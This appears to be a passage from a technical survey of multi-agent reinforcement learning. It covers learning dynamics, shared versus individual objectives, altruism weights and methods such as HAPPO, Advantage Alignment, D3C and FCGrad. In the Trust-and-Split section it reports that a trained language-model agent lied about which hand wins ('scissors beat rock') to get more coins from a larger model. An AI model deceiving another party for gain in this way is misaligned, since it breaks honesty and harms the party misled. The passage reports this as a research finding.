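where d(s) is the share of time the system spends in state s, with later visits discounted. The other agents' policies enter three times. They set the weights in the average, they affect the returns Qᵢ through later actions, and they help determine which states the system visits. In the two-agent game under the minimum, cooperating is worth 4y + (1 − y) = 1 + 3y and defecting is worth y + 2(1 − y) = 2 − y. The difference is 4y − 1, as in the table.

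An agent that learns without modelling the others therefore faces an effective environment made partly of their policies. This environment changes as they learn, which is the non-stationarity mentioned earlier. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, express it as

Jᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ at step k) ≠ Jᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ at step k + 1)

where Jᵢ is agent i's expected return and πᵢ is the same on both sides. If agent 1 always cooperates half the time, for example, the expected minimum is 1.5 + y, so agent 1's return rises or falls with agent 2's policy alone. The usual convergence proofs for single-agent learning assume a fixed environment and no longer apply. Old experience also becomes misleading, because it records how actions turned out with partners that have since changed.

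### What a common objective provides

When agents share the objective W, the environment is still nonstationary, but their updates are consistent with each other. Each agent computes the gradient of W with respect to its own weights. Together, these gradients form the gradient of W with respect to all the weights, so when the agents update simultaneously, the result is the same as one step by a single learner controlling all the weights. If the steps are small enough, W rises.

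Agents with a common objective all try to increase the same function, unlike agents with opposed objectives. Suppose two agents choose any numbers x and y, and both receive xy. Agent 1's gradient is then y and agent 2's is x. Starting from (1, 0) with a step size of 0.1, they move to (1, 0.1) and then (1.01, 0.2), and xy rises from 0 to 0.1 and then 0.202.

Now suppose agent 1 receives xy and agent 2 receives −xy. Their gradients are y and −x, so each step is at right angles to the line from the origin to (x, y). The agents therefore spiral away from the origin, where neither could gain by moving alone. With a step size of η, each step multiplies their squared distance from the origin by 1 + η², so at η = 0.1 the distance doubles in about 140 steps.

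### Convergence in Markov potential games

The agents' rewards don't have to be identical for their gradients to fit together. In a potential game, one function Φ tracks every agent's gain from changing its own policy. Leonardos, Overman and colleagues (2021), in *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games*, extend the idea to games with many states by requiring that, from every starting state,

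Φ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − Φ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) = Vᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − Vᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ)

where Vᵢ is agent i's expected return. Under a shared reward, Φ is simply the expected return that all the agents have in common.

The potential need not measure anything desirable. The two-agent game with its original, selfish payoffs, U₁ = 2 − x + 3y and U₂ = 2 − y + 3x, is a potential game because each agent's action changes its own payoff by the same amount as it changes Φ = −x − y. When selfish agents learn to defect, they maximize Φ, while their total payoff falls from 8 to 4. A system objective is useful because it makes the agents increase the function the designer cares about.

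Leonardos and colleagues prove that if every agent in a Markov potential game follows its own gradient, the agents reach an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no agent could gain more than ε by changing only its own policy. With exact gradients, the number of steps needed grows as 1/ε², so halving ε quadruples it. The bound grows as 1/ε⁶ when the agents estimate their gradients from samples, so halving ε multiplies it by 64. Ding and colleagues later reduced this exponent to 5 for a method that can handle very large numbers of states.

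These guarantees assume tiny steps. In the version with exact gradients, the step size is (1 − γ)³/(2nγA), where n is the number of agents and A is the largest number of actions available to any agent. For two agents with two actions each and a discount factor of 0.99, that is about one eight-millionth. Practitioners use much larger steps, so the guarantee no longer applies. In *Independent Natural Policy Gradient Always Converges in Markov Potential Games*, Fox, McAleer and colleagues (2021) prove that a faster variant also never lowers the potential if its steps are small. This variant rescales each gradient so that the probabilities of rarely chosen actions can still change quickly. They note that large steps can cause chaotic behaviour even in games with only one state.

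A game can lack a potential even if each of its states, taken alone, is a potential game. Leonardos and colleagues describe a game with two states, in which agent 1 receives 2 points in the first state and agent 2 receives 2 points in the second. The agents' actions don't affect the immediate reward, so each state alone is trivially a potential game. But each agent chooses 0 or 1, and the system changes state whenever their choices differ. Whatever one agent settles on, the other can choose the action that moves the system to the state it prefers. The agents are therefore in conflict, and the game as a whole has no potential. Giving all the agents the same reward in every state avoids this problem.

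The theorem's main limit is that it guarantees only a Nash equilibrium. With the minimum as the common objective, mutual defection and mutual cooperation are both Nash equilibria, with values of 2 and 4, and which one the agents reach depends on where they start. A third equilibrium is at x = y = 0.25, where both gradients are zero and the expected minimum is only 1.75.

### The climbing game

Agents can miss the best outcome even if they begin by trying every action equally often. *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998) shows this with the climbing game, in which both agents receive the payoff in the cell their two actions select.

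| | Agent 2 plays A | Agent 2 plays B | Agent 2 plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 plays A** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **Agent 1 plays B** | −30 | 7 | 0 |
| **Agent 1 plays C** | 0 | 6 | 5 |

The best outcome is for both agents to play A. But while agent 2 is still choosing at random, A gives agent 1 an average of (11 − 30 + 0)/3 = −6.3, B gives −7.7 and C gives 3.7. Agent 2's averages for A, B and C are −6.3, −5.7 and 1.7. Both agents therefore learn to play C. Against a partner that plays C, A gives 0 and C gives 5, so neither agent has a reason to switch to A.

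The agents don't stay at a reward of 5. If agent 1 nearly always plays C, agent 2 gets 6 by switching to B. Once agent 2 plays B, agent 1 gets 7 by switching to B too, and the reward stops rising. An agent that then moved to A alone would bring the reward down to −30. If agent 2 played only A and B, it would have to play A more than 77% of the time for A to become agent 1's best action.

Exploration slows even this partial climb. Suppose agent 1 plays C but explores with probability ε, choosing A or B equally often. Agent 2's expected payoff is then 6 − 17.5ε from B and 5 − 5ε from C, so B is better only if ε is below 8%. Agents usually explore less as training goes on, so switching from C to B eventually becomes worthwhile. But by then they rarely try other actions, so they take a long time to discover this. Claus and Boutilier proved that this kind of learning almost surely reaches an equilibrium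 if exploration declines suitably, but they warned that in complicated games it may take too long for the guarantee to be useful.

*Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) calls this failure relative overgeneralisation, in which agents prefer an action that does fairly well with many partner actions over one that does extremely well with only one. The methods for reducing noise don't correct it, because the average favours C. Subtracting a baseline shifts the estimated values of all an agent's actions equally, so their order stays the same. Giving the agents more information during training doesn't help either. Claus and Boutilier's "joint action learners" knew the value of every cell but performed little better, because they still chose actions by averaging over what they expected the other agent to do. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement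 Learning* (2024) reports the same for policy gradients. Agents with a critic that saw both actions had the same expected gradient as agents with separate critics, and both kinds settled on C.

One remedy is optimism, judging an action by how well it could turn out if the partner chose the best response to it. A is then worth 11, B 7 and C 6 to agent 1. In *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient* (2023), agents trained this way reached the best cell of the climbing game, while those trained without optimism did not. Optimism fails when several outcomes are equally good, since it gives the agents no way to settle on the same one. Claus and Boutilier found this in a game with two best cells, and got better results by weighting each optimistic payoff by how likely the partner seemed to choose the response it required. Optimism is also risky when rewards are random, because the best result an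 action has produced may have been luck.

### When learning noise undoes cooperation

Agents that have found a good joint action can also lose it. *The Price of Paranoia* (Ganguly, Jonnalagadda and colleagues, 2026) studies this in a Stag Hunt, where each agent has its own payoff. An agent that hunts stag gets 5 if its partner does too and −5 if not, while an agent that hunts hare always gets 2. If the partner hunts stag with probability q, the expected payoff from hunting stag is 10q − 5, which exceeds 2 only when q is above 0.7.

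Near this threshold, the partner's randomness makes it hard to learn which action is better. At q = 0.8, stag is worth 1 point more than hare on average, but its payoff has a standard deviation of 4. A few failed hunts can make the agent hunt stag less often, which gives its partner a reason to do the same. Once q falls below 0.7, both gradients point towards hare.

A shared reward would make cooperation easier to keep, but the agents would still abandon it if their partners became unreliable enough. If both agents received the total, each would get 10 for two stags, −3 for one of each and 4 for two hares. Stag would then be better whenever q was above 0.35, half the previous figure.

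Caution makes matters worse. An agent that penalises uncertain payoffs marks down stag but not hare, whose payoff is always the same. If it subtracts half a standard deviation from the value of stag, the threshold rises from 0.7 to about 0.87. (The paper's own formula for the rise divides by the difference between the best and worst payoffs, which doesn't follow from its definitions and makes the effect look smaller.)

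Ganguly and colleagues propose applying the caution to the learning updates instead. After hunting stag, the agent multiplies its update by 1/(1 + βσ²), where σ² is the estimated variance of the partner's choice and β sets the strength of the caution. The agent therefore learns more slowly from stag hunts when the partner is unpredictable. They predict that with β = 1 this lowers the threshold from 0.70 to 0.58, although their formula gives 0.68.

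The baseline determines whether the threshold falls. If the baseline equals the agent's current average return, the damping changes the size of the average step but not its direction, and the threshold stays at 0.7. If the baseline is still at 5 points from an earlier period of full cooperation, the threshold falls to about 0.63. The method therefore works by making the agent slow to give up on a partner that used to cooperate.

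In the main test, the damped agent kept hunting stag, while ordinary PPO settled at about 63%. The partner followed a random strategy and did not learn, so the experiment shows how an agent copes with noise, not how two learners affect each other. In a separate test, however, ordinary learning kept cooperation above 90% even with 40% partner noise, while agents that penalised risky returns fell to about 50%. The evidence against penalising risky returns is therefore more consistent than the evidence that ordinary learners need the new method.

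### Updating agents in turn

Even with a common objective and exact gradients, agents that update simultaneously can lower the shared reward if their steps are too large. Zhong, Kuba and colleagues (2023) illustrate this in *Heterogeneous-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, again with the reward xy. The agents start at −1 and 1, where the reward is −1. Agent 1's gradient is 1 and agent 2's is −1, so with a step size of 3 they move to 2 and −2, and the reward falls to −4. Either agent's step would have raised the reward if the other agent had not moved.

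If agent 1 moves to 2 first, agent 2's gradient becomes 2 instead of −1. Agent 2 then moves from 1 to 7, and the reward rises to 14.

Their second example has two actions, 0 and 1. The shared reward is 2 if the actions differ, 0 if both agents play 0 and −1 if both play 1. If each plays 0 more than 60% of the time, each agent's best response is to play 1. If both switch entirely to 1 at the same time, they get −1, the worst possible result. If one switches first, the other's best response is then to play 0, which gives them both 2.

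HAPPO (heterogeneous-agent proximal policy optimisation) applies this idea to neural networks. It uses a general fact about joint actions. The advantage of a joint action, meaning how much better it is than the team's average, can be split into one term per agent:

A(a₁, …, aₙ) = A₁(a₁) + A₂(a₁, a₂) + … + Aₙ(a₁, …, aₙ)

HAPPO splits the advantage of a joint action into a sum of terms, one for each agent. Each term is the extra advantage from that agent's action, given the actions of the agents before it in the sequence. Because later terms can depend on earlier actions, HAPPO doesn't have to assume that the agents' contributions are independent, as value-decomposition networks do. If every agent chooses an action with a positive term, the joint action must be better than average.

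In each round, HAPPO draws a random order and updates the agents one at a time. Collecting new experience after every update would be slow, so it reweights the existing experience. It multiplies the estimated advantage of each recorded joint action by

new probability of the earlier agents' actions / old probability of the earlier agents' actions

Suppose both agents in the second example played 0 with probability 0.7 when the experience was recorded, and agent 1 has since reduced its probability to 0.2. Cases where agent 1 played 0 now count 0.29 times as much (0.2/0.7), and cases where it played 1 count 2.67 times as much (0.8/0.3). Without the reweighting, agent 2 would value action 0 at 0.6 and action 1 at 1.1. With it, the values are 1.6 and −0.4, so agent 2 keeps playing 0.

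Zhong and colleagues prove that an idealised version of the algorithm never lowers the team's expected return, since an agent that can't find an improvement can leave its policy alone. They also prove that the policies approach a Nash equilibrium, provided every update order has some chance of being drawn. The practical algorithm uses estimated advantages and a few gradient steps per agent, so it only approximates the idealised version. In their experiments, HAPPO's lead over methods with simultaneous updates grew as the agents became more different. In StarCraft, where most agents are alike, it performed about as well as the alternatives or better.

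HAPPO works best when each agent has its own network. If agents share a network, updating one also changes the others before their turn to update, which corrupts the probability ratios (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2025, *Improving monotonic optimization in heterogeneous multi-agent reinforcement learning*). *SeeUPO* (2026) applies the sequential scheme to training language-model agents.

Having the agents update in turn doesn't solve the climbing game. When both agents play B, neither can improve the reward by changing its action alone, so the reward stays at 7.

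### Keeping individual objectives but anticipating responses

A designer who controls only some of the agents can't give every agent the same objective. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) instead trained each language model on its own payoff while accounting for how the other agent was likely to respond.

The experiments used three repeated games for two agents. The first was the Prisoner's Dilemma, with its name removed and its actions relabelled A and B so that the models would not recognise it. In the second, the agents divided hats, books and balls, which each agent valued differently, and both agents knew all the values. In the third, Trust-and-Split, they divided ten coins. Each agent received a private hand of rock, paper or scissors, and each coin was worth 10 to the agent with the winning hand and 1 to the other.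 The agents exchanged messages and then stated how many coins they wanted. If they asked for more than ten in total, the game divided the coins in proportion to their requests.

The cooperative strategy in Trust-and-Split is to report hands honestly and give all the coins to whichever agent values them more. Each agent averages 50 points over many rounds this way, compared with 27.5 if both always ask for everything.

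Ordinary training on each agent's own payoff made the models greedy. The researchers trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with GRPO, and in all three games every model ended with about the same payoff as greedy play. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, all of them had started above that level, so training removed their existing cooperation. In Trust-and-Split, the agents truthfully told each other their hands and then asked for all the coins.

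The alternative is Advantage Alignment, which Duque and colleagues had developed for small networks. It replaces agent 1's advantage at time t with

A₁(t) + βγ A₂(t) · Σ γ^(t−k) A₁(k)

where A₂ is the other agent's advantage, β is a weight, and the sum runs over all earlier steps k. The sum measures how well agent 1 has been doing recently. When it is positive, training reinforces actions that help the other agent. When it is negative, training reinforces actions that hurt it.

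Suppose cooperating now has an advantage of −1 for agent 1 and 3 for agent 2, and set β and γ to 1. If agent 1's past advantages add up to 1, its training signal is −1 + 3 × 1 = 2, and agent 1 learns to cooperate. If they add up to −1, the signal is −1 + 3 × (−1) = −4, and agent 1 learns to defect. A fixed altruism weight would give agent 2's advantage the same weight in both cases. Training requires the other agent's advantages, but the trained model can act without them.

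Using a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, the researchers compared the average rewards per round in Trust-and-Split under Advantage Alignment, training on each agent's own payoffs, and training on the sum of both agents' payoffs.

| First agent | Second agent | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoff | Own payoff | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Sum | Sum | 49.9 | 49.9 |
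| Sum | Own payoff | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Own payoff | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment | Sum | 44.9 | 37.1 |

Training on the sum worked best when both agents were trained that way. An agent trained on the sum got only 17.5 against a greedy partner, but this still fit its objective because the pair's total of 68.1 was higher than the 55 that two greedy agents earned together. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment lost little to greedy partners, but they earned less with each other than pairs trained on the sum and took some advantage of unconditional cooperators. A designer who trains every agent therefore has good reason to prefer the sum, while Advantage Alignment is more useful when someone else may have trained the partners.

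Advantage Alignment also affected what a new partner learned. A new agent trained on its own payoff against a fixed Advantage Alignment agent learned to cooperate, because greedy play no longer earned it more. A new agent trained against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model running with low reasoning effort, learned to exploit that model. The agent sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock, and the larger model accepted the claim and asked for fewer coins.

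Training was unreliable. Two of eight runs ended in greedy play, and all three runs with a different model, Olmo 3, ended in malformed text when the researchers reused the settings they had chosen for Qwen. Removing the term for the other agent's advantage led to greedy play in every run. In Trust-and-Split, learning also stalled without a baseline that compared games with the same random hands, because differences between hands then obscured the effects of the agents' choices.

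## Weighing an agent's own outcome against the system's

A designer can also train each agent on the mixed objective (1 − α)Uᵢ + αW, where Uᵢ is the agent's own payoff, W is the system's outcome, and a higher altruism weight α makes W count for more. The mixed objective can make learning easier when an agent's payoff mainly reflects its own actions, and it suits agents that belong to different owners.

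### The smallest weight that works

When W is the total, agent 1's mixed objective in the two-agent game is U₁ + αU₂, so a point for agent 2 is worth α points to agent 1. When agent 1 cooperates, it loses one point and agent 2 gains three. Agent 1's gradient is therefore −1 + 3α, which is positive when α is above 1/3. Agent 2's policy doesn't affect this gradient, so mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium and mutual defection stops being one at the same weight, 1/3.

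In other games, these two changes happen at different weights. If the payoff for exploiting a cooperator were 6 instead of 5, agent 1's gradient would be −1 − y + α(4 − y), where y is the probability that agent 2 cooperates. Mutual defection would stop being an equilibrium at α = 1/4, but mutual cooperation would become one only at α = 2/3. Between these weights, the agents would tend to settle with one cooperating and the other defecting.

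The threshold also depends on how the formula defines W. If W is the average payoff instead of the total, the threshold in the original game is 1/2. If the formula is (1 − α)U₁ + αU₂, it is 1/4. In each case, the agent starts to cooperate when the other agent's points count one third as much as its own.

A weight just above the threshold makes learning slow. The slope is 0.2 at α = 0.4, compared with 2 at α = 1. Agents that start with a 50% chance of cooperating and take steps of one tenth of the gradient therefore need 25 steps to reach full cooperation at α = 0.4, but only 3 at α = 1. The estimates are also noisier, because their standard deviation with the average subtracted as a baseline is 3 − α, which is 2.6 at α = 0.4 and 2 at α = 1. Keeping some private payoff reduces noise only in games where an agent's payoff depends less on the others than it does here.

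### Thresholds in larger games

Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, measured the threshold by training agents. Each of n agents keeps a share s of its reward and divides the rest equally among the others. This corresponds to an altruism weight of (1 − s)/((n − 1)s), so agents in the two-agent game can keep up to three quarters of their rewards, where the weight is 1/3. The researchers first trained the agents selfishly, then lowered s in stages of 18 million steps until the total reward was statistically as good as the best they observed.

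The experiments used two games with seven agents each. In Commons Harvest, apples regrow faster when more apples remain in a patch, and an empty patch never recovers. In Clean Up, apples grow only if agents clean a river, which earns them nothing directly. Total reward rose from 295 at α = 1/3 to 540 at α = 0.4 in Commons Harvest, and from 4,173 at α = 0.4 to 4,613 at α = 0.5 in Clean Up. In a recorded Clean Up run, one agent became a full-time cleaner and earned only its share of the others' apples.

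For agents that had never met other agents before this training, training at the threshold did slightly better than training with a shared reward. These agents also learned to cooperate at weights just below the threshold, though more slowly. The measured threshold is therefore the weight that gets agents out of selfish habits, and agents without those habits may need a lower weight.

*SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compares a range of weights in nine fast simulated games and also tests social value orientation, an idea from social psychology. This method gives each agent a target angle for the ratio between the others' average reward and its own, and penalizes the agent for missing it. A target of 45° means equal rewards, and 90° means the others get all of the reward. The table gives the average returns.

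| Game | Individual reward (α = 0) | α = 0.5 | Common reward (α = 1) | 45° target | 90° target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | 39 | 162 | 164 | 160 | 162 |
| Harvest: Open | 67 | 283 | 420 | 68 | 255 |
| Harvest: Closed | 71 | 311 | 338 | 75 | 310 |
| Harvest: Partnership | 69 | 292 | 342 | 72 | 234 |
| Clean Up | 0 | 1,780 | 970 | 51 | 1,411 |
| Coop Mining | 446 | 741 | 726 | 416 | 648 |
| Mushrooms | 232 | 415 | 398 | 292 | 401 |
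| Gift Refinement | 105 | 299 | 505 | 105 | 228 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma: Arena | 144 | 260 | 227 | 24 | 53 |

Common reward beat individual reward in every game, but it did poorly in Clean Up, where even α = 0.25 gave a return of 1,260. Guo and colleagues suggest that a common reward makes it hard for agents to tell which of their actions helped, and lets some of them leave the work to others. In Gift Refinement, agents make tokens more valuable by giving them away, and they lost a large part of the return at any weight below 1. No single weight was best across the nine games.

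The two-agent game shows why the 45° target gave poor results. Mutual defection gives equal rewards, so it meets the target exactly and remains an equilibrium however large the penalty is. With a 90° target, a penalty of more than 1.7 points per radian makes an agent cooperate whatever the other does. But the penalty can distort what agents learn, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma arena even the 90° target did worse than individual reward.

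### Mixing logarithms of payoffs

Agents that maximise a total payoff may divide it very unequally. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (Xu, Braud and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaces payoffs with their logarithms, as in the Nash product. For two agents, agent 1's objective becomes log U₁ + α log U₂.

Let R be the payoff for mutual cooperation, T for exploiting a cooperator, S for being exploited and P for mutual defection. Xu and colleagues show that mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium when

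α ≥ log(T/R) / log(R/S)

In the two-agent game this is log(5/4)/log 4, or about 0.16, roughly half the threshold for the total. By the same reasoning, mutual defection stops being an equilibrium only when α exceeds log(P/S)/log(T/P), which is log 2/log 2.5, or about 0.76. A lone cooperator's payoff halves from 2 to 1, which is a large loss on a logarithmic scale.

When α is between 0.16 and 0.76, both outcomes are equilibria, so the dilemma becomes a coordination problem. At α = 0.5, an agent does better by cooperating only if the other cooperates more than a third of the time. The thresholds also depend on where the payoff scale places zero. Adding 10 points to every payoff would change them to 0.29 and 0.39, but the threshold for the total would stay at 1/3. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) shows more generally that shifting or rescaling payoffs does not change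 the threshold for the total.

This analysis takes the logarithm of each round's payoffs. For games with many steps, Xu and colleagues instead take the logarithm of each agent's expected return. In the two-agent game, agent 1's gradient then becomes −1/U₁ + 3α/U₂, where U₁ and U₂ are expected payoffs. If the payoffs are equal, the gradient is positive whenever α is above 1/3. Both thresholds move back to 1/3, and the coordination problem disappears.

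Xu and colleagues tested their method in Clean Up with seven agents. With α, the weight on the logarithms, set to 1, agents trained on the logarithms collected about 120 apples per episode by the end of training, compared with about 40 for agents trained on the sum. Under the sum, only two agents learned to harvest, and the Gini index of inequality was close to 0.8. When the researchers varied α, agents collected the most apples at α = 0.7 and the fewest at α = 1, and the Gini index stayed between 0.05 and 0.2.

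Training lasted only 300,000 steps, compared with the 18 million that Willis and colleagues used for each stage, so the test is better evidence of how quickly agents learn than of what they eventually learn. Xu and colleagues also acknowledge that apples were too plentiful to create real scarcity and that they have no proof of convergence.

### Letting agents learn how much to share

Some designers change the weight during training. OpenAI Five, a team of five agents that played the video game Dota 2, used a "team spirit" setting that its developers raised by hand from 0.3 to 1. *D3C* (Gemp, McKee and colleagues, 2022) gives a formula for this setting, by which the change is equivalent to raising α from about 0.08 to 1.

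Gemp and colleagues' own method lets the agents find the weights. Each agent j divides its loss fⱼ among all the agents in proportions Aⱼ₁, …, Aⱼₙ, which are never negative and add up to 1. Agent i then learns from the loss it receives:

fᵢᴬ = A₁ᵢf₁ + A₂ᵢf₂ + … + Aₙᵢfₙ

Each agent controls how much of its own loss it gives to others. An agent that receives part of another's loss has a reason to help it, and the total loss stays the same.

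The agents adjust these proportions to reduce the price of anarchy. Calculating it for a whole game is infeasible, so each agent considers only the policies between the current one and the next, where it can calculate an upper bound:

ρᵢ = 1 + Δt · max(0, d log fᵢᴬ/dt + ‖∇ᵢfᵢᴬ‖² / (μ̄ fᵢᴬ))

Here Δt is the step size, ∇ᵢ is the gradient with respect to agent i's own policy, and μ̄ is a constant the designer chooses. If μ̄ is 1, the bound exceeds 1 whenever the other agents' learning makes an agent's loss fall more slowly than it would from the agent's own learning alone.

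The researchers simplified this in practice. The update for agent i's proportions is

Aᵢ ← Aᵢ − η ∇[ max(0, dfᵢᴬ/dt + ε) + νD(Aᵢ) ]

where η is a learning rate, ε is a small constant, and D is a penalty, with weight ν, for giving away too much. An agent whose loss is falling keeps its current proportions, apart from the penalty, and one whose loss is rising changes them.

In the two-agent game, if both agents keep a share s of their payoffs, each agent's payoff changes at a rate of 2(3 − 4s). Selfish agents, with s = 1, see their payoffs fall, so they start to share. The payoffs stop falling at s = 3/4, equivalent to α = 1/3. With a positive ε, the agents share slightly more, so they learn to cooperate.

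Agents usually can't calculate how their proportions affect everyone's learning. In reinforcement learning, each agent instead makes a small random change to its proportions and keeps it for a random number of training steps. If its return falls, the agent moves its proportions the other way.

Gemp and colleagues first tested D3C on a road network with Braess's paradox, where an extra link raises four selfish drivers' travel times from 65 to 80 minutes. D3C brought the ratio of the drivers' travel time to the best possible time close to 1. In a ten-player version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, it reduced the price of anarchy from 10/9 to about 1. In the Coins game, where an agent that takes the other's coin gains 1 point and the other loses 2, D3C came close to the best total score, though agents sometimes went back to defecting for a while.

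D3C also spread the work more evenly in Clean Up with five agents. Agents trained on their total reward always ended up with three harvesting and two cleaning. With D3C, they took turns, and every agent earned something.

Kwon, Agapiou and colleagues, in *Auto-Aligning Multiagent Incentives with Global Objectives*, studied whether sharing losses could also serve objectives other than the total loss. In one of their games, each of two agents chooses a number from 0 to 1. Selfish agents choose 0, and the total loss is lowest when both choose 0.5. Sharing can lead the agents to outcomes where both numbers are below 0.5 or both are above it, but not to one where agent 1 chooses 0.2 and agent 2 chooses 0.8. The agents could reach every outcome if they were allowed to discard part of their losses. Sharing also has no effect when all the agents already have the same objective.

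### Combining gradients

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Individual and Collective Objectives in Multi-Agent Cooperation*, leave the rewards alone and change the gradients. Their altruistic gradient adjustment, AgA, moves the agents' weights against

g_c + λ(g + H g_c)

where g_c is the gradient of the collective loss and g lists each agent's gradient on its own loss. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the collective loss, so H g_c shows how the collective gradient changes as the agents learn. The algorithm chooses the sign of λ to turn the update towards stable points of the collective loss and away from unstable ones.

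In the two-agent game, the total changes at a constant rate with each agent's probability of cooperating, so H is zero. If the agents learn these probabilities directly, the rule reduces to a fixed altruism weight of 1/(1 + λ), and they cooperate only if λ is below 2. Li and colleagues found that λ = 100 worked best in their larger tests. In this game, that value would make both agents defect, so any advantage over a fixed weight has to come from the curvature of the collective loss.

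In a two-player public goods game with a best possible total of 3, AgA reached 2.90, compared with 2.81 for training on the collective loss and 2.32 for training on individual losses. In Clean Up with five agents, AgA's total of 105 was about 56% higher than the next-best method's. In a StarCraft II task modified so that each of ten units earned rewards for its own damage, AgA won 93% of battles, 24 percentage points more than the next-best method.

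Each AgA step took 2.7 times as long as a step of ordinary training on individual losses, but in the public goods game AgA needed about a third as many steps. The larger tests used three random seeds. In Clean Up, AgA's collective loss included a term for equal rewards, so the result may partly reflect a different objective.

Kim and Sycara (2025), in *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment*, aim more directly at equal returns. Their method, FCGrad, checks whether an agent's individual gradient g_ind conflicts with its gradient g_col on the average return of all the agents. If the two don't conflict, it uses (1 − β)g_ind + βg_col, where β is a fixed weight. They conflict if their dot product is negative. If they do, and the agent's own return is no higher than the average, the update is

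g_ind − (g_ind · g_col / ‖g_col‖²) g_col

The update leaves out the part of the individual gradient that would lower the average return. For example, if the individual gradient g_ind is (−1, 1) and the gradient of the average return g_col is (1, 0), the update is (0, 1). If the agent's own return is above the average, the update is instead g_col without the part that would lower the agent's own return.

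Kim and Sycara prove that a small enough step by one agent lowers neither that agent's own return nor the average, though another agent's step can still lower the first agent's return. An update of zero also satisfies the guarantee. In the two-agent game, the individual gradient is −1 and the gradient of the average is +1, so removing the conflict between them leaves a gradient of zero, and the agents never learn.

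They also prove that each agent's return approaches the average if conflicts keep occurring. The two-agent game meets the stated conditions, but if one agent starts out exploiting the other, neither changes its policy and the gap between their returns never closes. The proof therefore also has to assume that the update is not zero.

The tests used four random seeds and included a version of Coins in which 15 of 16 coins belonged to one agent, and versions of Clean Up and Harvest in which some agents started closer to the apples. The table gives the Gini index, which is lower when returns are more equal.

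| Training method | Unequal Coins | Clean Up | Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual reward | 0.509 | 0.522 | 0.136 |
| Collective reward | 0.474 | 0.558 | 0.182 |
| Both gradients, fixed weights | 0.048 | 0.266 | 0.146 |
| AgA | 0.238 | 0.331 | 0.123 |
| FCGrad | 0.010 | 0.223 | 0.093 |

In Clean Up, FCGrad had the highest minimum return and about the same average as training on the collective reward. But most of the gain in equality came from combining the two gradients with fixed weights, and its rule for conflicting gradients added less. AgA learned poorly in this version of Clean Up, unlike in Li and colleagues' results, so its performance seems to depend heavily on the set-up.

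### Exploitation by selfish agents

Selfish agents can take advantage of altruistic ones. In the two-agent game, an agent with α above 1/3 keeps cooperating with a partner that always defects. It gets 1 point when it could get 2 by defecting, and its partner gets 5. Suppose each agent has an owner who chooses α and cares only about that agent's payoff. The owners then face the same Prisoner's Dilemma that two selfish agents would. If both choose α above 1/3, each gets 4. If one switches to α = 0, that owner gets 5 and the other gets 1. If both switch, each gets 2.

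Guo and colleagues found that a single selfish agent in Harvest: Open severely reduced the others' returns, because it took the last apples in patches that the others had left to regrow. When walls divided the apples between two rooms, it took more than one selfish agent to do this much damage. In routing, mixing selfish and altruistic travellers can also harm the whole system.

Binding agreements can protect altruistic agents if the rewards they exchange are real payments, not just training signals. Suppose both agents in the two-agent game have agreed to give each other a quarter of their payoffs. If agent 2 then exploits agent 1, agent 1 ends up with 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 5 = 2 points, as much as under mutual defection. Agent 2 ends up with 4, no more than it would get by cooperating. Willis and colleagues propose that fishing nations share part of their profits in this way, so that each has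 less to gain from overfishing.

Letting agents voluntarily give each other reward is a weaker method. *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting* (2021) proves that agents give nothing at any pure-strategy equilibrium of a one-shot game. The option to give can still make agents more likely to reach the better equilibrium of a Stag Hunt during training, but it can't create a cooperative equilibrium in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

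In a Stag Hunt, altruism can even benefit the altruistic agent. *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2017) studied pairs in which only one agent counted its partner's reward as much as its own. In the earlier example, such an agent hunts stag if its partner does so more than 35% of the time, while a selfish agent's threshold is 70%. The altruistic agent is therefore slower to stop hunting stag, which gives its partner more chances to learn that hunting stag together brings a higher reward.

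In two-agent tests, one altruistic agent worked almost as well as two. With five agents, the result depended on which agents played each other. An altruistic agent at the centre of a star-shaped network helped a lot, but even several altruists sometimes made little difference when every agent played every other. Peysakhovich and Lerer also warn against weighting a partner's reward above the agent's own, since the agent may then learn behaviour that hurts itself and lowers the total.

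Another defence is to make the agent's altruism depend on how well it is doing. Xu and colleagues' objective does this when the logarithm applies to expected payoffs. An agent then learns to cooperate more only while the other agent's payoff is less than 3α times its own. Against a partner that always defects, an agent with α = 1 ends up cooperating two thirds of the time and gets 1.33 points, while one with α = 0.5 cooperates 22% of the time and gets 1.78.

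Inequity aversion subtracts one penalty from an agent's reward for being ahead of others and another for being behind. In the two-agent game, a penalty of more than a quarter of a point for each point of lead makes exploiting a cooperator worth less than cooperating. But mutual defection remains an equilibrium, because an agent that switched to cooperating alone would lose a point and also fall behind.

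In *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games*, Kong, Huang and colleagues (2024) let each agent decide how much reward to give each partner at every step. The agent estimates its own return given what the partner just did, subtracts the return it would expect from the partner's usual behaviour, divides by the range of possible returns, and sets negative results to zero. In the two-agent game, a partner that cooperates with probability y receives a share of 1 − y when it cooperates and nothing when it defects.

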